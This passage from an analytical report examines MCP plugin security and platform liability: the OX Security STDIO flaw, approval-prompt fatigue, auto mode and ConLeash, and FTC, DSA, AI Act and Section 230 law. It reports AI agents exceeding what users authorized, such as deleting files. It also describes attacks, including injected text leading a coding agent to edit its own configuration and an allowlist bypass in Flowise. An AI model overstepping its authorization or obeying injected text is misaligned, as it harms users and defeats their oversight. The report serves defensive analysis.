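Only the integrator knows for certain what its server does with a call. In the notes service, "delete" might move a note to a recycle bin for 30 days or erase it permanently. ChatGPT can't distinguish the two unless the integrator accurately describes what "delete" does.

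Yan tested how much software could learn from a tool's published name, description and inputs. A language model read this information for 100 MCP tools and classified what each could do, such as spend money or delete data. It agreed with human annotators about the main action for 90% of the tools, but it matched their full set of labels for only 69%. Yan then simulated rules that banned one kind of action. The model's mistakes let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

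Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate for ordinary tools is probably lower. But the annotators, like the model, saw only the published information. If a description was false, both would have been wrong, and the test would have counted this as agreement.

The integrator also knows who may do what. If two colleagues share a folder, the notes service records which of them may delete from it. *The New MCP Specification*, an article by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri from the security company Akamai, says that MCP's July 2026 revision gives integrators more of the checking to do. When the notes service pauses a deletion to ask for approval, it can send the host a record of the unfinished task, which the host later returns with the user's answer. Someone could alter the record in between, so the service has to verify that it still refers to the same user and notes.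 The specification warns integrators about this but doesn't prescribe a method.

Akamai sells protection against such attacks, and the revision also removed some older risks, such as session identifiers that an attacker could steal. Still, the example is sound. The attacker may control the host, so the host can't verify the record for the integrator.

The integrator can't see what the user asked the agent to do. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP servers can't see the agent's intent. A notes service, for example, receives a valid request to delete last year's drafts, but not the conversation that led to it. It can check the user's permissions, but only the host can check that the user wants the drafts deleted.

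### Objections to central control

A platform that can block unsafe plugins can also block plugins for other reasons, such as competing with its own products. Anthropic can remove software from its directories for any reason, and OpenAI lists its own connectors alongside outside apps. Neither fact shows that the company has treated a competitor unfairly, but an integrator whose product competes with the platform's has reason to worry if the platform decides what counts as unsafe.

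Review also delays publication, which can make users less safe. If OpenAI had to approve every change to a plugin's server, an integrator who discovered a security flaw could not fix it until a reviewer approved the change.

Both objections apply mainly to listing review. A host that requires user confirmation before every deletion treats all integrators alike and doesn't delay anyone's release. Someone who distrusts gatekeepers could therefore consistently want ChatGPT to enforce confirmation and still oppose stricter review for the directory.

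Open protocols raise a different problem because they have no gatekeeper. MCP's maintainers can change the specification and the official code libraries (SDKs), but they can't make anyone adopt the new version. Defenders value this flexibility, and in the dispute described next they argued that a universal standard should avoid strict limits on what developers can run, according to TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

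### OX Security's finding about local servers

Many MCP servers run on the user's computer. The host starts one by running a command, usually from a configuration file, and then exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (STDIO), the basic text channels between programs. In April 2026, OX Security, which sells software security tools, argued that this design was a critical flaw.

The official SDKs run whatever command the host gives them. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that if the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error only after the command has run. Running the command is harmless if the application's developer wrote it, but dangerous if an outsider can supply it. OX found applications that allowed this, some without requiring the outsider to sign in, and its researchers ran commands on six companies' live platforms.

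OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* estimates up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. That figure and the 150 million downloads mostly indicate how widely people use the code. An attacker can exploit an application only if outside input can reach the command, and OX doesn't show that this was true of 200,000 systems. The working attacks on named products are stronger evidence.

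OX wanted Anthropic to make one change to the protocol or its SDKs that would protect everybody. It proposed several possibilities:

- **Fixed commands:** the SDK would start only servers described in a manifest, or only commands on an approved list.
- **A "dangerous mode" setting:** developers would have to turn it on before their application could run arbitrary commands.
- **Sandboxing:** the protocol would isolate the commands that it starts.
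- **Marketplace standards:** each listing would need a standardized security manifest.

Townsend, writing for SecurityWeek, reported the last two along with a proposal to phase out STDIO connections that don't filter their input.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic declined to change the STDIO design. OX's advisory quotes only one word of Anthropic's reply, "expected". According to OX's paraphrase of the rest, Anthropic called the design a secure default and said that developers were responsible for filtering input.

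It is fair to say that Anthropic considered the behavior intentional. Its detailed reasons are less certain, because the account of them comes from a company that was publicly criticizing Anthropic.

The MCP project's own documents are clearer. The Model Context Protocol security policy covers flaws in the specification and the official SDKs, but it refers to a list of intentional behaviors that don't count as vulnerabilities. Attacks through STDIO are among the most common of these. According to Cantina's *MCP stdio code execution risk*, the project's guidance also treats setting up a local server as a risk that requires explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing. Host developers must provide all three, but the maintainers can't make them do it, as with the human approval clause.

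### Is STDIO just ordinary software installation?

Ben Hirschberg, a co-founder of the security company ARMO, accepts OX's research but not its conclusion. *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) lists many common programming tools that also read a command from a file and run it. A package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, can run a script as it installs. Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code, starts programs from files much like MCP's. Hirschberg thinks OX singled out MCP because Anthropic's name attracts attention.

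The comparison shows that MCP isn't unusual, but other tools' weaknesses don't justify leaving MCP's unfixed. In 2025, attackers used npm's installation scripts to spread a worm through more than 795 packages. Hirschberg also rates pnpm, an alternative to npm, as better protected against such scripts, which suggests that the makers of a shared tool can improve its defaults without making it useless.

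Hirschberg concedes that AI agents change the problem. The older tools assume that a person has reviewed a file before the computer runs it, but an agent can now write the file itself after reading a malicious web page. Hirschberg calls this a problem for the whole ecosystem, not just for Anthropic.

How much an SDK change would help depends on who supplies the command. If a website lets visitors enter a command, the site's developer can remove that option. A "dangerous mode" setting would have warned developers as they created the risk, though it would not have blocked anything. OX says developers got no warning.

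If a user installs a malicious server, restricting the command would do little, because the attacker also wrote the program that the command starts. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* presents a version of this argument as Anthropic's strongest technical one, which is that filtering would either break the connection or move the attack one layer down. A marketplace could refuse to list the server, but OX reported that nine of the 11 marketplaces it tried accepted a harmless test entry.

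If injected text leads a coding agent to edit its own configuration, the host is best placed to stop it by showing the edit and waiting for approval. OX found that Windsurf, an AI code editor, changed the file without first showing the user the edit. Of the editors OX considered vulnerable, only Windsurf could be attacked without any action from the user.

OX's own results also count against its proposal for a list of approved commands in the SDK. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, already allowed only certain commands, and OX's researchers got around this in one step by using an approved command to run another. OX concluded that improvised filters are not enough, but a list in the SDK could fail in the same way unless it also restricted each command's arguments.

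OX's best proposal is therefore probably the "dangerous mode" setting, which would take little work to add and would reach every developer who updated the SDK. OX had to contact developers one at a time, as Rehberger had done with plugins, and the process was slow again. OX made more than 30 disclosures, and its advisory lists ten affected products, only three of them patched. OX reported a flaw to the maintainers of LangFlow, which IBM owns, on 11 January 2026, and they did not directly acknowledge it until 18 March.

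MCP's ownership makes it harder to say who should act. Anthropic gave the protocol to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* notes that Anthropic was still responsible for the SDKs.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

A confirmation step protects only the people who read it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, while its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most prompts concern routine commands that a careful person would approve too, so these rates don't prove carelessness.

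Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that tested carelessness more directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which software rather than the user reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

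The results warrant caution, partly because the testers weren't working on their own projects and so had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also published the results while it was making auto mode the default in Claude Code, a change it later announced for most Claude apps. Testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

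The testers and auto mode also tended to miss the same commands. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding a tired person to an automated check therefore seems to protect less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, auto mode missed 17%. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic wrote that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

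People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 US adults who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. They had short, plain descriptions to read and no other work to do, and they finished in under two and a half minutes. This suggests that people can judge prompts reasonably well when there are few of them and they are clear, although these participants still allowed about 40% of the unrequested actions.

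Professional developers don't necessarily do better. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often. Perhaps heavier users hear about more incidents and also see more approval prompts.

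Careless approval has also contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, for instance by showing a routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see. Some reports fall into both groups.

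### Designs that reduce habitual approval

In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who decided on each action individually. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

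Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, which weakens the comparison a little. It is also unclear why people who had just written rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them.

Narrower approvals look more promising. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, software that sits between a host and its MCP servers. When an agent tries to search the user's files, the user can allow searches within one folder instead of allowing the search tool everywhere. Later searches prompt the user only if they go outside that folder.

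Before a trial with 16 people, 13 of them said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% under ordinary prompts, but each approval covered only a limited area. Earlier approvals covered 41.9% of tool calls, so those calls needed no new prompt.

The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions and identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them and auto mode caught six. The comparison favors ConLeash because the researchers counted the kind of problem ConLeash looks for, while auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. ConLeash also relies on a language model that took almost five seconds to analyze each call, a delay that many users would not accept without some way to prepare the analysis in advance.

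Another option is to ask users for approval less often, but on larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of these rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but users are evidently reading the plans. A plan can't cover actions the agent decides on later, so a check is still needed at the moment of deletion.

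Better information would help users with the prompts that remain. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that prompts are most informative for plans and file edits, while the far more common prompts for single commands often show only the command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone. They also warn platforms not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. This is a good reason not to offer an "Always allow" button after a long run of prompts.

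Approvals can also expire when the approved item changes. Hirschberg cites direnv as a model, a programming tool that ties each approval to a file's exact contents and requires a new approval after any edit. A host could do the same for a local server's configuration or a tool's published definition, but not for code on an integrator's server.

### Who can see each problem, and who can stop it

The platform has to build almost all of these improvements, because they change what the host shows or when it prompts the user. The integrator has to provide accurate information, such as whether a deleted note can be recovered.

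Both parties also have work to do after something goes wrong. The integrator has the server's logs and can repair the fault. The platform may notice a pattern in complaints from many users and can disable a plugin for everyone, as OpenAI did with Chat with Code. An open protocol's maintainers can do neither for software that other people run.

The table assigns six safeguards on this basis. For input checks, "developer" means the integrator when the input goes to a tool, and the maker of the host application when the input is a command that starts a local server.

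| Safeguard | Who can see the problem | Who can stop it | What fails if that party does nothing | Where people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User confirmation | The host sees the request and the call; the integrator knows the effect | The host | Unwanted actions run before the user can object | Whether a person or software should review routine actions |
| Input checks | The developer whose code receives the input | The same developer | Harmful input reaches the service or the user's computer | Whether shared SDKs should also restrict or warn about commands |
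| Access scopes | The integrator knows what its tools need; the user sees what they request | The service that holds the data, and the user who grants access | One mistaken call can affect the whole account | Whether hosts should limit each approval further, for example to one folder |
| Honest descriptions | The integrator, or a reviewer who runs the tool and checks its effects | The integrator by correcting them; the platform by rejecting the tool | The host may skip a prompt, or the user may approve the wrong thing | Whether open marketplaces should verify what they list |
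| Changes after approval | The platform sees new definitions; only the integrator sees new server code | The platform can hold a new definition; the integrator controls the code | An approved tool starts doing something nobody reviewed | Whether every change should need new approval, even if this delays repairs |
| Incident response | The integrator has the logs; the platform receives complaints from many users | The integrator can repair the fault; the platform can disable the plugin | The same fault harms more users | Who should fix a weakness that many products inherit from shared code |

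## Can a platform be held liable for a rule it does not enforce?

A platform runs the clearest legal risk when it tells users it makes checks that it doesn't make. The law seldom requires a platform to check every plugin, so leaving a rule unenforced is usually not an offense in itself. The European Union and the United States differ on whether the platform must pay for harm that an integrator caused.

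### Facebook's "Verified Apps" badge

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought two cases against Facebook that involved outside apps. Facebook opened its site to other companies' games and quizzes in 2007. Users who installed one gave its developer access to parts of their profile.

From about May to December 2009, Facebook charged developers $375 to apply for app verification, or $175 for students and nonprofits. About 254 apps received a "Verified Apps" badge, a green check mark and a higher place in search results. Facebook had announced the program as a way to identify apps that were "secure, respectful and transparent". According to the complaint in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, Facebook took no steps to verify the security of these apps beyond any it took for other apps.

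Another charge in the complaint more closely resembles a failure to enforce a rule. Facebook told users that apps would access only the information they needed to work. But until July 2010, a quiz about a television show could often read a user's relationship status. The FTC alleged that Facebook's statement was false, but did not allege that quiz developers had misused the information.

The FTC proposed a settlement in 2011 and made it final in July 2012. Facebook paid no fine, but it accepted a 20-year order that forbids it from misrepresenting how it verifies other companies' privacy or security protections. The order also required Facebook to run a privacy program and have an outside professional assess the program every two years. Each violation of the order could cost Facebook up to $16,000.

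The commissioners disagreed about how far the order reached. The majority wrote that Facebook would be liable if an app's conduct contradicted Facebook's promises about it. J. Thomas Rosch, who dissented, wasn't sure the order clearly covered deceptive apps that Facebook knew or should have known about. His example was a Washington Post reading app in which people who chose the "only me" setting still shared the articles they read with the app's other users.

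### The 2019 case over uneven enforcement

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order. Much of the complaint concerns Facebook sharing data about users' friends with app developers despite the friends' privacy settings. One of its six counts concerns Facebook's rules limiting how developers could use data and banning them from passing it to data brokers.

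Facebook generally did not vet developers before giving them access to data and only required them to check a box agreeing to its policies. Software confirmed that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but nobody at Facebook reviewed the policy itself. OpenAI's privacy policy requirement for custom GPTs has the same weakness.

Facebook relied instead on punishing violations it learned about later. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the speed and severity of the punishment depended partly on how much the developer benefited Facebook financially. Facebook did not tell its outside assessor about this. When it investigated possible misuse in 2018, it couldn't determine where most of the data had gone.

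Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, which the FTC (2019) called the largest penalty ever imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy. The commissioners approved the settlement 3–2. The penalty covered the whole case, so it doesn't show how much Facebook would have paid for poor enforcement alone.

A judge approved the settlement in April 2020. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) is unusually specific about how Facebook must enforce its own rules:

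- Each developer must certify every year that it follows the rules, and state why it needs each type of data.
- Facebook must cut off a developer that doesn't certify, after allowing up to 30 days to fix the problem.
- Facebook must monitor developers through manual reviews and automated scans, and test their compliance at least once a year.
- Facebook must base penalties only on the violation's seriousness, the developer's malicious conduct or past violations, and the law.

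These terms include both attestation and rechecking, but they don't expressly require Facebook to test each app before giving it data. The outside assessor can no longer rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say.

After the settlement, the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then renamed Meta, had also misrepresented developers' access to private information from 2018 to June 2020.

### What the Facebook cases mean for other platforms

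No court ruled in either case on whether Facebook had broken the law. Facebook denied the first set of allegations and neither admitted nor denied the second. The orders bind only Facebook, and the charge of uneven enforcement depended on the privacy program that the 2012 order required. The FTC would need another legal basis to bring that charge against a company with no such order.

The FTC could allege deception, as it did over Facebook's badge. Anthropic's "Verified" label looks similar, but Anthropic does test every tool in a Verified connector, so the main allegation against Facebook wouldn't fit. The label's June 2026 wording, which mentioned security, carried more risk than the later version. The official MCP registry would be harder still to accuse of misleading anyone, because it tells people to assume little or no moderation. A platform can therefore comply with deception law by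 checking more or, more cheaply, by promising less.

The FTC could also allege unfairness, which doesn't require a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. In 2016, a federal judge held Amazon liable on this basis for charging parents for purchases their children had made in apps without permission. Amazon hadn't required a password for many of these purchases.

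The Amazon ruling is a closer parallel to a missing confirmation step than either Facebook case, and it came from a court. But Amazon billed the parents itself, whereas if a notes plugin deletes a user's drafts, the platform could argue that the integrator's server did the deleting. The FTC could reply that the platform's host sent the request without requiring the user's confirmation.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

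The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, exempts hosting services from liability for illegal content they don't know about, provided they act quickly once they find out. A host doesn't lose this protection just because it checks content voluntarily. Article 8 prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, so a regulator could not use the DSA to make OpenAI search every plugin for illegal activity.

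Hosts that also make users' information available to the public, including app stores, are "online platforms" and have further duties. An AI directory plausibly qualifies, because it publishes names and descriptions that integrators supply. A private connector that one company adds for its own staff probably does not, because it is not offered to the public.

| DSA provision | What it requires | Would it cover an AI directory? |
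|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Apply the service's own restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately | Probably |
| Article 16 | Let people report illegal content, and act on the reports | Probably |
| Article 23 | Suspend users who often post clearly illegal content | Probably, unless the operator is a small company |
| Article 30 | Collect traders' identity details and try to check them | Only if consumers make contracts with traders through the directory |
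| Article 31 | Make random checks for products that official databases list as illegal | Only if consumers make contracts with traders through the directory |
| Articles 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from how the service enforces its terms | Only if it belongs to a service designated as very large |

Article 14 comes closest to regulating unenforced rules. It applies to a service's restrictions on what users may provide, which could include a directory's ban on misleading tool descriptions. A regulator could plausibly use it against a platform that excused its most profitable developers from a rule, as Facebook allegedly did. It is less clear whether a platform violates Article 14 if it never enforces a rule against anyone, since the article mainly protects people from arbitrary restrictions.

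Most of the other duties concern illegal content, and breaking a directory's rule isn't necessarily illegal. A plugin that deletes notes without asking may violate the platform's policy without violating any law. Malware on ClawHub is different, because distributing malware is a crime in EU countries.

The marketplace rules depend on whether installing a plugin creates a contract between the user and the integrator. It probably does if the user buys a subscription through the directory, but this is much less certain if the user adds a free plugin for a service they already use. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the details that a marketplace must collect, including a trader's address, identity document and payment account. If these rules covered ClawHub, its original requirement of a week-old GitHub account would fall far short. But many of its publishers may be hobbyists rather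 than traders, and the DSA exempts small operators from the marketplace rules.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts its search users in the EU at 159.1 million, far above the threshold of 45 million. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

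It is uncertain whether these duties extend to plugins. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT should be treated as a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform, largely because it offered custom GPTs made by its users. On that view, OpenAI would also have to assess the risks of its platform features. OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs, but the argument applies at least as well to the plugins replacing them.

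The European Commission chose the search engine category for ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that its decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's different functions. They think the chat function might count as a "related system", which would bring it into the risk assessment. A plugin that supplies search results might qualify in the same way, but the case for one that only deletes notes looks weaker.

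OpenAI already treats part of its catalogue as subject to the DSA. OpenAI's transparency report for 2025 covers its catalogue of GPTs but doesn't list a directory of apps or plugins. The app directory was still new at the end of that year, so OpenAI may add it to the next report.

Access to data could matter more to outsiders than the risk assessments. Approved researchers can request unpublished data to study systemic risks in the EU. If the designation covers plugins, a researcher could ask how many OpenAI rejects and why, which would help show whether its review works.

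### What the AI Act says about tools and components

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of an AI system and the supplier of a tool used in it to sign a written agreement, but only if the system is high-risk. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a use that the Act generally treats as high-risk. If the software uses another company's tool to read CVs, the two companies need an agreement. The directory where the first company found the tool does not have to sign the agreement or check the tool. The rule also exempts suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source license, an exemption that would cover many MCP servers and agent skills.

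Few plugins are likely to meet the definition of a high-risk system. A notes plugin, for example, usually connects an assistant to an ordinary database, so it may not be an AI system. If a directory offered a complete high-risk system, the directory's operator might count as a distributor and have to check that the system had the required safety marking and documents. OpenAI and Anthropic also have duties as makers of general-purpose models, but those duties concern the models, not the software in their directories.

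These high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain products, such as toys, that already have their own safety laws.

### Deleted notes under the EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It explicitly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Because OpenAI updates ChatGPT continually, courts may have to decide when a new version counts as a new product.

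If a defective notes plugin erases someone's personal drafts, its integrator could be liable as the manufacturer. The directive covers the destruction of data, except data used for professional purposes, so a student might recover the cost of restoring lost drafts, but a consultant who lost client files could not. If the data can be restored from a free backup, there may be no loss to compensate.

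The directive also doesn't cover privacy violations or purely financial losses, so it would be little help to someone whose private email reached a stranger or whose money went to a dishonest seller. Other laws, including the EU's data protection rules, may cover some of those cases.

The user could try to hold the platform liable as well, by arguing that ChatGPT was defective because it sent a deletion without asking. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider how it works with other products that people can be expected to connect to it. The lack of a confirmation step would be relevant, though a court might find that the user had turned confirmations off.

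A claimant could also argue that the plugin is a component of ChatGPT. A manufacturer is responsible for a defective component that it authorized someone else to connect to its product. According to the directive's preamble, merely making a connection technically possible doesn't count as consent. OpenAI could rely on this when a user connects a custom server on their own. The defense would be weaker for a plugin that OpenAI reviewed, approved and listed, although a court might still decide that approving a listing is different from making the plugin part of ChatGPT.

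This gives platforms a reason not to review plugins, because a platform that reviews them may look more responsible for them than one that admits anything. But review should also prevent some of the harm that leads to claims.

A marketplace that isn't the manufacturer can be liable as a last resort if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or someone under its control, supplied the product. The injured person must also be unable to find a liable company in the EU, and the marketplace must have failed to name one within a month of being asked. A platform that has verified its integrators' identities is therefore better protected.

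Injured users will also find it easier to get evidence. Once they have presented a plausible claim, a court can order a company to disclose relevant documents, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The documents might include a platform's review records, which users don't normally see. However, the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the author of a free skill on ClawHub might not be liable under it.

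### US platform immunity under Section 230

US law protects platforms more than EU law does. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike the EU's immunity for hosts, this protection generally doesn't end when the service learns about the harmful material.

In *Diep v. Apple*, people who had lost cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app in the App Store sued Apple. In 2024, an appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred claims that Apple should have kept the app out or removed it, but not claims about Apple's own statements on the safety of its store and its review process. The claims about Apple's statements still failed because the plaintiffs had not described the alleged deception in enough detail.

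A directory that only lists a malicious plugin would probably have a similar defense. The defense is weaker if the platform's own product contributes to the harm. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The court reasoned that the claim concerned how Snap designed its product, not what users had published.

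A user whose notes disappeared could likewise argue that ChatGPT should have asked before sending the deletion. OpenAI's model also writes the tool call, so OpenAI would struggle to describe the call as somebody else's information. But if injected text from a stranger's email led the model to make the call, OpenAI could argue that the harmful content came from outside. Even if the user defeated the Section 230 defense, they would still have to prove that OpenAI had a legal duty to prevent the deletion and that its failure to do so caused the loss.

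### What an indemnity clause changes

Under Anthropic's directory terms, the developer indemnifies Anthropic, which means promising to cover its losses. If a user won $10,000 from Anthropic because of a faulty connector, Anthropic could seek to recover that amount from the connector's developer. OpenAI's terms for custom GPTs also shift responsibility to the builder.

These clauses don't stop a user from suing the platform, because the user never agreed to them. The EU directive also prevents companies from using any contract to limit their liability to an injured person under its rules. An indemnity also gives a platform no defense when a regulator objects to the platform's own statements, as the FTC did with Facebook's badge.

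The developer's promise to reimburse Anthropic is worth only as much as the developer can pay. A large software company could cover a serious loss, but someone who maintains a connector in their spare time probably could not. The EU directive allows the opposite arrangement, in which a manufacturer agrees not to recover its costs from a small company that supplied a defective software component.
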